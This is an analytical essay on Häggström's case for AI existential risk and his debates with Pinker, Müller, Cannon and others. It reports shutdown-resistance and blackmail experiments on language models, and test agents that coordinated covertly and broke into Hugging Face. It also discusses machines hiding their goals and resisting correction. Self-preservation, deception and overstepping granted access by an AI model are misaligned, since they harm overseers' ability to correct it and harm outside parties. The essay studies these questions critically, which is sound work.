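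Omohundro's list also includes self-protection, acquiring resources, preserving goals and self-improvement, but adds replication and efficiency. Concealment, which Häggström includes, makes systems especially hard to test. If a dangerous machine would behave well until it was ready, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. In a footnote on his blog, Häggström asks what evidence there is against a superintelligent AI already existing and waiting. He credits the worry to the philosopher John Danaher, who compared believers in AI catastrophe to theologians who hold that no amount of visible evil counts against a good God. The comparison is uncomfortable for Häggström, but it has less force for systems that are still too weak to plan a deception. Their good behaviour is stronger evidence of safety, which is one reason to study a system's goals while it is developing.

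*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's drives, points out that some humans reject powerful careers, trade mental sharpness for other pleasures or distrust cleverness on religious grounds. It argues that the theory tacitly assumes either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that those same humans would develop the drives if somebody made them superintelligent. Häggström can accept that machines would differ, because the machine in his argument has one clear goal and pursues it competently, whereas humans want many things at once and are often unsure what they want. It therefore matters whether real AI systems will be like the machine he describes.

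### How a paperclip maximiser would judge a change of goal

Häggström argues that even a very intelligent paperclip maximiser would not give up its goal for a more sensible one. He imagines the machine considering a switch to a goal people would prefer, the preservation of ecosystems. Because it has not yet switched, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a trillion trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and only a few million by switching, it will keep its goal.

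A machine that reasons like this would also try to stop people from changing its goal. Häggström concludes that if a superintelligent machine's final goal is to maximise paperclips, we are probably doomed, so people must give an AI goals they like before it becomes superintelligent.

The same reasoning can occasionally favour changing the goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a still more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the maximiser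 adopts the new goal.

Häggström adds that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory intended partly to make an agent immune to blackmail. He first used the example in an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did so because it had discovered a worthier goal, then its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, rather than to maximise them.

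In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against goal preservation. They say that being rational about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. A machine that drops its paperclip goal at noon may have pursued that goal well until then. After noon it cannot be failing to pursue the goal, because it no longer has it. They conclude that the machine never acts irrationally.

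They may be right about what that kind of rationality requires. People often abandon plans, and we don't usually criticise someone who has given up the violin for not practising. But Häggström's machine chooses actions by predicting how many paperclips will result, including long after the choice. If it considered rewriting its goal just before noon, it would predict fewer paperclips and reject the option. The paper therefore does not show that such a machine would change its goal. It does undermine any claim that every intelligent agent must resist change, since an agent could be very good at pursuing its current aims without caring whether it has the same aims tomorrow. Whether AI developers will end up with agents that plan like Häggström's depends on how they train them.

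### Getting the goals right in advance

Häggström divides alignment into two problems. The technical one is how to load the desired goals into the machine. The ethical one is what those goals should be, who decides, and whether they decide democratically or by some other procedure. He considers both extremely difficult. Solving only one would not help much, because engineers who could reliably install any goal might install a dictator's, and even if philosophers agreed on the perfect goal, someone would still need a way to get it into a machine.

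Häggström borrows Yudkowsky's idea that human values are fragile, meaning that a superintelligent machine acting on a slightly wrong version of them could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky has elsewhere imagined a machine that understands everything people value except their dislike of boredom. It might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to reach a similar conclusion, that human values are complex and hard to specify.

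Leaving something out of a machine's goal does so much damage because the machine maximises what the goal includes. Suppose a machine controls 100 fields, each of which can hold a factory or a park, and its goal counts only factories. It builds factories on all 100 fields, leaving no parks. A machine with the same faulty goal that was weaker or maximised less fully might have left half the fields alone.

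Since 2017, language models have made part of the technical problem easier. They can discuss kindness, boredom and the value of parks in detail, so nobody has to define these things by hand. But a system may be able to describe what people value without giving those values any weight in its choices, just as a historian can explain the aims of a regime she despises.

Häggström argues for starting alignment research early even if superintelligence is decades away, because solving alignment may well take all of those decades, leaving little or no room for delay. If superintelligence were 30 years away and alignment took 30 years to solve, for example, starting ten years late would leave people living with superintelligent machines for ten years before they knew how to align them. Researchers who start early do risk studying the wrong kind of machine, and some work from before language models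 now looks remote from the systems people use. That risk is a good reason to keep revising the research, but it doesn't justify waiting, because there will be no clear signal that the right time to start has come.

Pinker gave a simpler answer in Brussels, saying that a machine given the goal of surviving would do anything to survive, even destroy us, so people should not build such stupid systems. This annoyed Häggström, who says he had sketched the Omohundro–Bostrom theory about 20 minutes earlier. According to that theory, a machine will try to survive even if nobody gives it that goal, because it cannot achieve its other goals once it is switched off. Häggström allows that "don't build them" could be read as support for alignment research, but thinks it makes the problem sound much easier than it is.

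In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker also says that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", although aggression comes from the evolutionary history of one species of primate. At the meeting he suggested that a machine might just as well have more feminine qualities, such as compassion. Häggström found this barely more relevant than asking whether the next planet astronomers discover will be male or female. The theory does not require the machine to be aggressive or to enjoy power. Pinker is right that a machine need not share the taste for domination that evolution gave humans, but it could take over all the available electricity without that taste.

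Bentley was confident for a different reason, writing that even if superintelligence were possible, there is no evidence that it would want to hurt us. He argues that people will shape AI to their needs as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets, and that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill all humans. He is right that AI companies select heavily for helpfulness. But dog breeders could see how each generation behaved and stop breeding from the animals that bit, and no dog could pretend to be tame until the breeder was helpless. The comparison works best for systems that people can still inspect and correct, and Häggström is less worried about those.

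### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

In 2021, Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had conducted the expert survey with Bostrom, made the most direct philosophical attack on the theory. They reduced the case for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
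3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

They argued that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, the whole range of human abilities and more, but instrumental intelligence in the second, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Human abilities include thinking about ethics and about whether one's goals are worth having. A machine that greatly exceeded people at such thinking would notice that killing everyone for paperclips was wrong, and would change its goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not notice, but it would not be superintelligent in the sense of the first premise.

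Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Believers in the theory readily imagine it reasoning that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they never imagine it reasoning that killing all humans is bad. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should not extend to ethics.

Häggström answers that the machine need not stop there. It could consider whether killing all humans is bad without accepting that it is. Greater intelligence makes one less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine's only standard, then it is also false that killing all humans is bad. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that the statement is true and still have no reason to care. In his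 view, all the abilities in the argument, including thought about goals, are instrumental, so "intelligence" means the same thing in each premise.

The question then becomes whether anything is good or bad independently of anyone's goals. Häggström says ethics would save us only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would make the agent act on it. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he is sceptical himself. But he concedes that if it is true, most of his reasoning fails. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was slightly circular, because it assumed that a machine could hold a fixed goal of maximising paperclips, which his opponents deny.

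Even if he is wrong, humans might not be safe. Bostrom discusses the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent machine would then have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested that people who could still choose the machine's values compromise by giving it nearly all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for humans.

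Häggström also reports an intermediate possibility suggested by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. A machine that revises its goals might end up with one of a limited number of goals, whatever goal it began with. Alignment researchers would then have to work out which of these were good for people, and give the machine a starting goal that would lead to one of them.

Häggström treats the remaining doubt about whether intelligence leads to morality as a matter of probability. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 12% if intelligence did not lead to morality, and zero if it did. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance that it did should then put the risk at 9%. Häggström's own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next 100 years was around 10%, close to a figure published by the philosopher Toby Ord. This estimate is his personal judgement,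 which the philosophical argument does not rule out but does not otherwise support.

Häggström had examined his own theory before Müller and Cannon did, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019). The paper discusses four objections. One concerns goals that refer to themselves, as in the dog example, and another concerns moral realism. A third comes from Tegmark, who doubts that goals made of human concepts stay well defined when a machine comes to understand the world as arrangements of particles. The fourth is that human motives are messy. Häggström considers none of them conclusive, but says that they call for caution and that the theory needs a more rigorous foundation.

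The messiness of human motives seems to me the wrong thing to pass over quickly, given how AI has developed.

 

Humans are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has observed, and they rarely have a single final goal that explains everything else they do. *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), Danaher's interview for Philosophical Disquisitions, covers incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Developers train language models on a huge variety of human writing and then on many separate tasks. The resulting models may be more like bundles of habits than paperclip maximisers, and the theory gives much less guidance about such systems.

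### A model with four end states

Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to find out how much convergence follows from rationality alone. Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, A, B, C or "off", and can reach A, B and C only by staying on. Each state has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the state with the highest value.

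Each of the four end states is equally likely to rank highest, so "off" ranks highest under a quarter of the possible goals. Under the other three quarters, the agent does better by staying on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. With n end states, one of them "off", the fraction of goals under which it does better by staying on is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

The result depends on how one draws the goals. If every goal gives A, B and C the same value, there are effectively two options, and only half of all goals favour staying on. If the values of A, B and C lie between 0 and 1/2 while "off" can have any value up to 1, only 3/8 of goals favour staying on. A developer could push the fraction close to zero by training the agent to prefer "off" whenever somebody asks for it.

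Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved much more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over goals. In the small model, an agent that is still on and can choose between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random values. An agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random value.

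Turner and colleagues compare each goal with its rearrangements, so their theorems do not require every goal to be equally likely. For example, four different values can be assigned to four states, one of which is "off", in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest value in 6 of these, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues show that in environments with the right symmetries, most rearrangements of a goal make it best to keep options open. But developers do not choose among rearrangements at random, and the theorems are about agents that act optimally, which no trained system does.

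The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumes randomly chosen desires in *Instrumental Convergence?* and asks what a rational agent would then tend to do. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and also to leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He finds no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

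Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. The small model illustrates one difficulty, which is that an agent can prefer to stay on without doing anything to anyone. To reach Häggström's conclusion, one must also assume that the agent can resist people, that it would lose less by resisting than by complying, and that it would gain by taking what they need. A mathematician who learns French to keep her options open gains power in Turner's sense without reducing anyone else's.

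These criticisms weaken confident predictions of doom more than Häggström's essay, in which he argues only that catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth preventing. But they leave him without a general proof that powerful AI will be dangerous whatever its goals. To show that it will be dangerous, he needs evidence about the systems people actually build.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

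By 2025 researchers could test instrumental convergence on systems that understood what being switched off meant, which nobody could do in 2017. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, describe giving models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warning them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so they could finish. In all, the experiments covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, one model interfered in up to 97% of trials, while others seldom or never did.

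The models' resistance to shutdown resembles what Häggström predicted, because nobody had given them a goal of surviving and they could not finish their work after a shutdown. But the resistance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, reran a version of the test for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They think those models had received two conflicting instructions and guessed wrongly which one mattered more.

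A commenter on the Human Progress newsletter similarly argues that models that resist in one set-up comply in another, which suggests role-play or a habit tied to particular wording more than a lasting goal of staying alive. Another participant answers that today's models do not need a stable drive for self-preservation. Instrumental convergence predicts resistance as a way of completing a task, so the lack of a separate survival instinct is not evidence against the theory. However, the sensitivity to wording is evidence against the idea that these models pursue one goal steadily in all circumstances. Developers also reward models in training for completing tasks, so a model may have learned to get past obstacles without planning for its own survival.

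Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In one experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It read that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

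The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have the same goal, and some leaked secrets over a conflict of goals without a threat of replacement. Blackmail became rare when the researchers removed both. Telling the models not to do these things helped but did not stop them all. These results are closer to Häggström's list than the shutdown tests are, because the models appeared to protect both their goals and their continued operation.

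But the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step and there were few other ways out, and a model trained on fiction may simply continue the plot. Anthropic acknowledged how artificial the scenario was and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of trials when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, against 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. That makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting for the testers, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what causes its behaviour.

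Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this area of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and human-like behaviour. They ask for proper control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Anthropic's variations provide some of these controls, but researchers have not yet agreed on a test for whether a model has a goal in Häggström's sense.

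### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents did serious harm in the real world in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

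METR thought the agents were trying to learn how the evaluation would score them more than to steal the answers. This fits Häggström's account of instrumental goals quite well. OpenAI had asked the agents to succeed in a test, and they treated a real company's computers as a means to do so. They showed no sign of the hatred or lust for power that Pinker attributes to fictional machines.

The incident supports some parts of the theory more than others. Acquiring information and access helped the agents with their task, but METR's account does not show that they were trying to survive or to protect a final goal. A simpler explanation is that training had rewarded high scores by almost any method, and the agents kept pursuing them that way in a setting where it did harm. A few agents may also have spread the idea to hundreds of others through the messages, so the 700 attackers may not be 700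 independent pieces of evidence. About 500 agents from the same company and in the same evaluation did not take part.

The agents were also far from superintelligent. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, moved to contain them and later paused some of its training. Häggström's argument is about a system that people could not contain, and the attack cannot show how such a system would behave. The attack does show a problem with Pinker's advice not to build such stupid systems, because OpenAI built one without meaning to.

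## Häggström's dispute with Pinker over optimism, weapons and public discussion

Häggström and Pinker also disagreed in Brussels about how people should think and talk about danger. Pinker thought alarm about AI could itself do harm. Häggström thought Pinker's confidence went beyond the evidence and his advice would leave people unprepared.

### What "rational optimism" could mean

In Bentley and colleagues, Häggström recalls that the event's title contained the term "rational optimism". The title only asked whether it was rational to be optimistic, but the term appears in a heading of the European Parliament's (2017) announcement. At first he took the term for a contradiction, because he regarded both optimism and pessimism as "biased distortions of the evidence at hand". In his view, a rational person believes only what the evidence supports. In 2024, Häggström explained that someone who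 gives humanity a 99% chance of a good future is not automatically an optimist in this sense, since the evidence might justify the figure. He was objecting to people who announce, on too little evidence, that all will be well.

Häggström objects to how people reach a belief, but a belief reached through poor reasoning can still be true. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's work on "positive illusions", such as the assumption that the future will be mostly good. Biased reasoning produces these illusions, but they are not always false. Evidence that Pinker leans towards good news would therefore not show that he is wrong about AI.

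On reflection, Häggström decided that another kind of optimism could be rational, and he titled his essay "Remarks on artificial intelligence and rational optimism" (as listed in Häggström, 2017, *Three papers on AI futurology*). A rational optimist in his sense has a well-calibrated view of the future, accepts that the future is not fixed, and acts on the "working assumption" that the chances of a good future may depend on what people do today. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Superintelligence can arrive only once, so nobody can check a forecast of it this way, and calibration here can mean little more than matching one's confidence to the strength of the evidence.

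A woman who expected disaster with 90% probability would meet this definition if the evidence justified her forecast and she worked to prevent the disaster. Pinker's optimism goes further, because he thinks the record of progress gives good grounds for expecting more of it, though he does not think progress is automatic. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he borrows the economist Paul Romer's distinction between a child who waits for Christmas presents and a child who wants a treehouse and sees that she could build one with wood, nails and some help. Pinker recommends the second attitude, which is fairly close to Häggström's.

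Häggström provisionally assumes that our actions today can affect the chance of a long and prosperous future in predictable ways. He admits that the world may be too chaotic for anyone to tell whether a given action makes such a future more or less likely, but we do not know that it is, so he thinks the assumption makes sense. For example, a safety programme might raise the chance of a good future by one percentage point in a predictable world and do nothing useful in a chaotic one. Someone who thought the two equally likely should expect a gain of half a percentage point, and would lose only the cost of the programme if the world proved chaotic.

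This is a good reason to look for helpful actions, but people can still choose harmful ones. For instance, a badly designed safety law might drive research into secrecy. We also can't tell from the assumption how much to spend, because that depends on what else the money could be used for.

### The 2024 blog post

In 2024 Häggström still rejected deliberate bias toward optimism or pessimism, but he now asked which mistake would be worse. Too much optimism may lead decision-makers to go ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may persuade researchers, politicians and the public to give up.

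Häggström had once thought that Yudkowsky should show more humility about his very dark forecasts, which might demoralise the researchers who admired him. He changed his mind after seeing a graphic by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that showed how difficult alignment might be on a scale from trivial, through inventing the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. Since nobody knows how difficult alignment is, Häggström concluded that experts should report their honest estimates. If Yudkowsky pretended to be more hopeful, he might help persuade a developer to release a system that looked safe in the laboratory but was not. Häggström still found Yudkowsky's view overconfident.

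He made an exception for pessimism about cooperation, because undue pessimism there can be self-fulfilling. Whether companies and countries can agree not to build a dangerous system depends partly on whether they believe the others will hold back, while solving the technical problem of alignment depends mostly on how hard it is.

An example with invented payoffs shows how. Two companies can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each values the outcome at 10, and if both race, at 4. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 6q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 2q, from racing, so it should hold back if q is above 50%. If both companies put q at 60%, both hold back, and if both put it at 40%, both race. Either way, each company sees its rival do what it had thought more likely.

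Häggström's 2017 definition doesn't help in choosing between these two forecasts, because either would seem accurate afterwards. Someone who wants a good future has a reason to encourage the more hopeful forecast. But trust works only with certain payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, each company would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do.

Häggström had in mind Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the United States to race towards AGI and had dismissed the idea that the Chinese Communist Party might hold back unless American superiority forced it to. A reader of the blog replied that China's leaders could want to avoid a catastrophe and still have stronger reasons to race. Häggström granted that they would face conflicting incentives and that he had little evidence either way, but he objected to Aschenbrenner's certainty.

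### Autonomous weapons and the Manhattan Project

Häggström cites Pinker's view of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, as his example of irrational optimism. His essay in Bentley and colleagues quotes a 2015 open letter he had signed with thousands of other scientists. The signatories predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no expensive or rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become as common as the Kalashnikov rifle. Terrorists, dictators and warlords would then buy them on the black market to carry out assassinations or kill members of one ethnic group.

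Pinker answered that only a madman would build anything as horrible as a swarm of robots that attacked people it recognised by their faces. He added that madmen no longer have the opportunity, because large teams, not lone geniuses, now do the engineering. Häggström replied that Pinker was ignoring arms races and the military-industrial complex. States have used large teams to develop equally terrible weapons for more than 70 years, most famously in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He asked why such efforts should suddenly stop.

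Pinker's argument about teams has some merit. A large project needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. But the Manhattan Project shows how little this can achieve. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The work continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience in 1944, having learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

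The people who build such weapons need not be mad either. They may want to deter an enemy or keep their own soldiers out of danger. The US Navy was already testing drone swarms in its LOCUST programme when the collection came out, according to Current Affairs' *The Importance Of Not Having Autonomous Killer Robots* (2018). *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* counts at least eleven states that had announced military swarm programmes by 2021. According to The Nation (2024), some American strategists want swarms whose members share data and change tactics together, rather than drones that serve as junior partners in human-led teams. Pinker's exact example, a swarm that hunts individuals by their faces, has not come true, but large organisations of apparently sane people are developing most of its components.

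Drones in the war in Ukraine can already finish an attack by themselves after an operator has picked the target and jamming has cut the radio link. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked governments to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty banning weapons that work without human control. As of October 2026, no such treaty is in force.

The letter's signatories were also very confident. Most states have given up biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and although some have cheated, these weapons are far less common than rifles. Häggström's later argument about cooperation gives a reason to be careful with the words "virtually inevitable", since a government that believes them has less reason to hold back.

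This part of the dispute does not depend on superintelligence. In his Swedish book on thinking machines (Fri Tanke, 2021), Häggström puts military AI among the "down-to-earth" questions, which arise even without a breakthrough to AGI. A reader could consistently agree with him about weapons and with Bentley about superintelligence.

### Whether another warning makes people give up

Pinker also argued in Brussels that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might overwhelm people and make them give up on the future. He makes the argument more fully in *Enlightenment Now*, where he writes that humanity has only so much money, brainpower and anxiety to spend, and that adding exotic dangers to a list of real ones makes the real ones seem less urgent. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents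 who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

The survey makes his worry plausible, but it doesn't show that belief in doom makes people feel helpless. People who already feel helpless may be more likely to believe in doom. The survey also doesn't show how one more warning affects someone who has already heard several.

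Häggström allowed that Pinker's speculation might have some merit, but thought the response should depend on whether the risk is real. If the risk of an AI apocalypse is spurious, nobody should waste time on it, whether or not the subject overwhelms people. If the risk is real, Pinker is recommending that we ignore something that may kill us all. Surviving the nuclear threat and solving the climate crisis would be much less valuable if an AI catastrophe followed. If we do not know whether the risk is real, Häggström thought, we should discuss the question openly and try to find out. He added that this approach best fits the Enlightenment values that Pinker defends.

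Häggström's answer works well against anyone who would suppress the question altogether. It is less convincing as an answer to Pinker's worry about discouragement, because people have to decide what to say before they know which case they are in, and any discouragement does harm in both. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the chance of a nuclear one is 3%, and the two are independent. Humanity then has a 92.2% chance of avoiding both. If public warnings cut the AI risk to 4% but discouraged people enough to raise the nuclear risk to 3.5%, the chance of avoiding both would rise to 92.6%, and the warnings would be worthwhile. If they raised the nuclear risk to 5% instead, the chance would fall to 91.2%, and keeping quiet would have been better. We cannot learn from the two-case argument which of these is closer to the truth.

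Researchers can also work on a danger without alarming the public. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, and few people worry about them. Alignment research could proceed similarly if it needed only a few hundred specialists and some money. But it would be much harder to persuade companies to hold back, or parliaments to make them, without voters who understood why. A debate for lawmakers, like the one in Brussels, falls between specialist work and a public campaign.

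In a post on 27 October, four days after he published his answer to Pinker, Häggström gave two reasons for not publicizing how weak the evidence was that a breakthrough in AI was more than a few years away. The first was that people who discuss strange subjects may need to sound sober, and the second was that there was "probably no use in creating panic" if nobody could solve alignment in so short a time. He wondered whether these reasons should have stopped him from writing the post.

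### Experiments on AI risk and present harms

A related objection, more common since 2018, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased policing or discrimination in hiring. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Schneier on Security (2023) argues more mildly that we should not dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, but should not let them stifle efforts to develop safeguards.

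The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

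Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. There were enough participants that a large drop in concern would probably have been detected.

This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence against Pinker, who was talking about nuclear war and the climate, and about people giving up after years of bad news, which is much more than a few headlines. People may also tell a survey that they are worried and do nothing about it. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term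 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Governments and funders might be distracted even when the public is not. For example, a ministry that sets up an office for catastrophic risks may have fewer staff left for discrimination cases. The 2026 review does not rule this out, and it mentions Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

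*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds several doubtful. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that rapid development then caused the concern about existential risk. Even if the talk attracted investment, someone would still have to show that the investment distracted people from current harms.

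### Pinker's wider case against alarm

Pinker's fullest statement about AI is his essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), which is stronger than his remarks in Brussels. It argues that people who prophesy technological disaster underestimate ideas, laws and institutions. His main example is surveillance. He argues that technology is not the main cause of repression, because Western countries did not become steadily less free as it advanced. Governments guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people still wrote with quills, and today the most technologically advanced countries tend to score highest for democracy and human rights. He also thinks that panic is harmful, because exaggerated fears of terrorism push governments into collecting citizens' phone records to prove that they are doing something.

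Pinker's argument is serious, and Häggström's comparison of him with climate deniers is unfair to it. But the argument shows that institutions have mattered more than technology so far, and technology could still matter a great deal under bad institutions. A dictator who wants to track everyone needs some way to do it, and cameras that recognise faces are cheaper than millions of informers.

Pinker's best evidence about safety is that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. Engineers and governments achieved this by studying accidents and changing designs and rules. He expects them to treat AI the same way, testing it before use and adjusting it constantly. This seems a reasonable hope for most AI systems, because they fail often and on a small scale. The accidents behind Pinker's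 figures left engineers free to try again, but Häggström fears a failure that nobody survives to study, or one that leaves in charge a machine that will not let people correct it.

Häggström and Pinker agree more than their dispute suggests. Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He concludes that a machine without the drives of male primates would have no reason to seize power, but he does not discuss instrumental convergence in his essay.

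Pinker adds that AI systems are idiot savants with little ability to handle new problems, and that a machine with a will to power would be an "impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it. Häggström (2021) answers both points in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, though he directs only the first answer at Pinker. He describes a program that was better than any human at solving puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. It apparently never learned that a box in a corner is stuck there, which every beginner notices. A machine might likewise become dangerous while lacking common sense. He also observes that people exert much of their control over the world through language, so a machine that was good enough with words might obtain the human cooperation that Pinker thinks it would need.

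In Brussels, Pinker pointed out that the millennium bug had not caused a global catastrophe. Many people had feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because programmers had stored years as two digits. Häggström replied that one false alarm is no evidence about a different danger, just as we can learn nothing about greenhouse gases from the ancient fear that the sky would fall. Programmers had also spent years correcting the fault, although countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

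A long run of false alarms would be better evidence than one, and Pinker lists several, including the population bomb, suitcase nuclear weapons and swarms of tiny self-copying machines. Suppose there had been 20 comparable predictions and all had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, would give the next prediction a 1/22 chance of coming true, or about 4.5%. That is still alarmingly high for the end of humanity. A record of extinction predictions is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

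Pinker also speculated that people who warn about AI are competing for status and research grants. He returned to this in 2019, writing in reply to his critic Phil Torres that Torres was trying to make a career out of the threat. Häggström compared such arguments to what climate deniers say about climate scientists, though he conceded in 2017 that the case for climate risk is considerably more solid than the case for AI risk. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. Häggström did not always follow this rule himself, writing in January 2019 that Pinker's wish to paint a rosy picture of the world had badly tainted his judgement.

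Torres had accused Pinker of misusing quotations in *Enlightenment Now*. The book places Stuart Russell among experts publicly sceptical that advanced AI threatens humanity, and Pinker defended this by quoting Russell's remark that "there are reasons for optimism". Häggström checked the eight-paragraph answer containing the remark and found that Russell takes the danger very seriously and uses the phrase to introduce a list of things people could do about it.

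## Brundage's conditions for a good outcome

In his essay in Bentley and colleagues, Brundage argues that AI could do people enormous good if humanity first overcomes the technical, ethical and political difficulties of developing it and spreading its use. He calls this view conditional optimism, and like Russell's optimism, it depends on what people do about the danger.

### What conditional optimism claims

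Suppose today's world is worth 0, a world in which people had solved the problems would be worth 100, and people have a 10% chance of solving them. Brundage's claim is only about how good the world would be if they succeeded, so someone who accepts it can still expect AI to go badly.

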